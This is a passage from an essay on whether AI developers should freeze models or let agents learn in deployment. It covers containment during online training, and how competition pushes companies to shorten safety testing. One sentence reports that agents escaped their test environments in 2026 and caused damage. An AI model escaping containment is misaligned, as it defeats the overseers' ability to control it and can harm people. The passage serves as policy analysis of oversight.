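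How much that matters depends on the pace of the work. If each experiment takes a month, the developer has about 24 opportunities to retrain the agent between experiments, and a few days for each retraining would cause little delay. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experiments take may naturally slow AI progress. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds, waiting weeks for an update would be a severe handicap. But the developer can train the model on the problem on its own systems, as with AlphaProof. The weights then change while the model works on the real problem, so the developer has to contain the model like any other in training.

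The online rival should therefore have its clearest advantage on new problems that give fast feedback but whose data has to stay with the customer. One such problem might be getting an unfamiliar production line to work, if it takes an agent months. Even there, the advantage is hypothetical, because one factory provides few examples and current training methods need many. An online agent that learned too slowly to benefit from those few examples would be no better than a frozen agent with good notes, and it would be harder to test.

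### Pressure to test less

Even if freezing is more efficient, competition could push companies to cut back on the testing that makes it safer. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time it takes to make a trade, a faster algorithm can at most double the speed of trading. The company therefore gains more from removing the human as the algorithm improves.

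The same arithmetic applies to releases. Suppose a developer spends 20 days collecting data, then ten days training and then 30 days testing. If AI tools made the first two steps instantaneous, the cycle would fall from 60 days to 30. Any further reduction would require shorter testing. Automated tests could save time without reducing safety, but some checks, such as waiting a month to see whether a repair has lasted, can't go any faster.

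Customers can see the benefits of a quicker release much more easily than the risks. Suppose testing would have found a dangerous fault in one version out of 20. A rival that released 12 untested versions in a year would have a 54% chance of avoiding such a fault. If it did, its customers would get every improvement a month earlier and see no reason to complain.

Two developers who both freeze their models still face this pressure, because each can gain by testing for a little less time than the other. Patel observes that the three leading AI companies change places every month or so, which leaves little room for a long delay. He also expects the first versions of continual learning to be "broken", because laboratories have an incentive to release new methods quickly.

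Some pressures work against rivals that learn in deployment. Gwern says regulation and fear of rare disasters may make companies slow to give AI systems more autonomy. A hospital may prefer a frozen model because its test results still apply to the version in use. OpenAI accepted costly delays to training, but only after its agents had escaped their test environments in 2026 and caused damage.

The pressure on developers depends partly on what they expect to happen if they come second. Patel thinks a company that suddenly produced a complete solution to continual learning would win. He expects gradual progress instead, with competitors copying each advance and diminishing returns from each additional agent. For instance, if an agent's failure rate were proportional to n^(−0.3), where n is the number of copies at work, a rival with twice as many copies would have a failure rate only about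 19% lower. A developer could then spend an extra month on testing and still catch up. But a developer who expects the first company to take the whole market has a reason to cut that month, even if the expectation is wrong.
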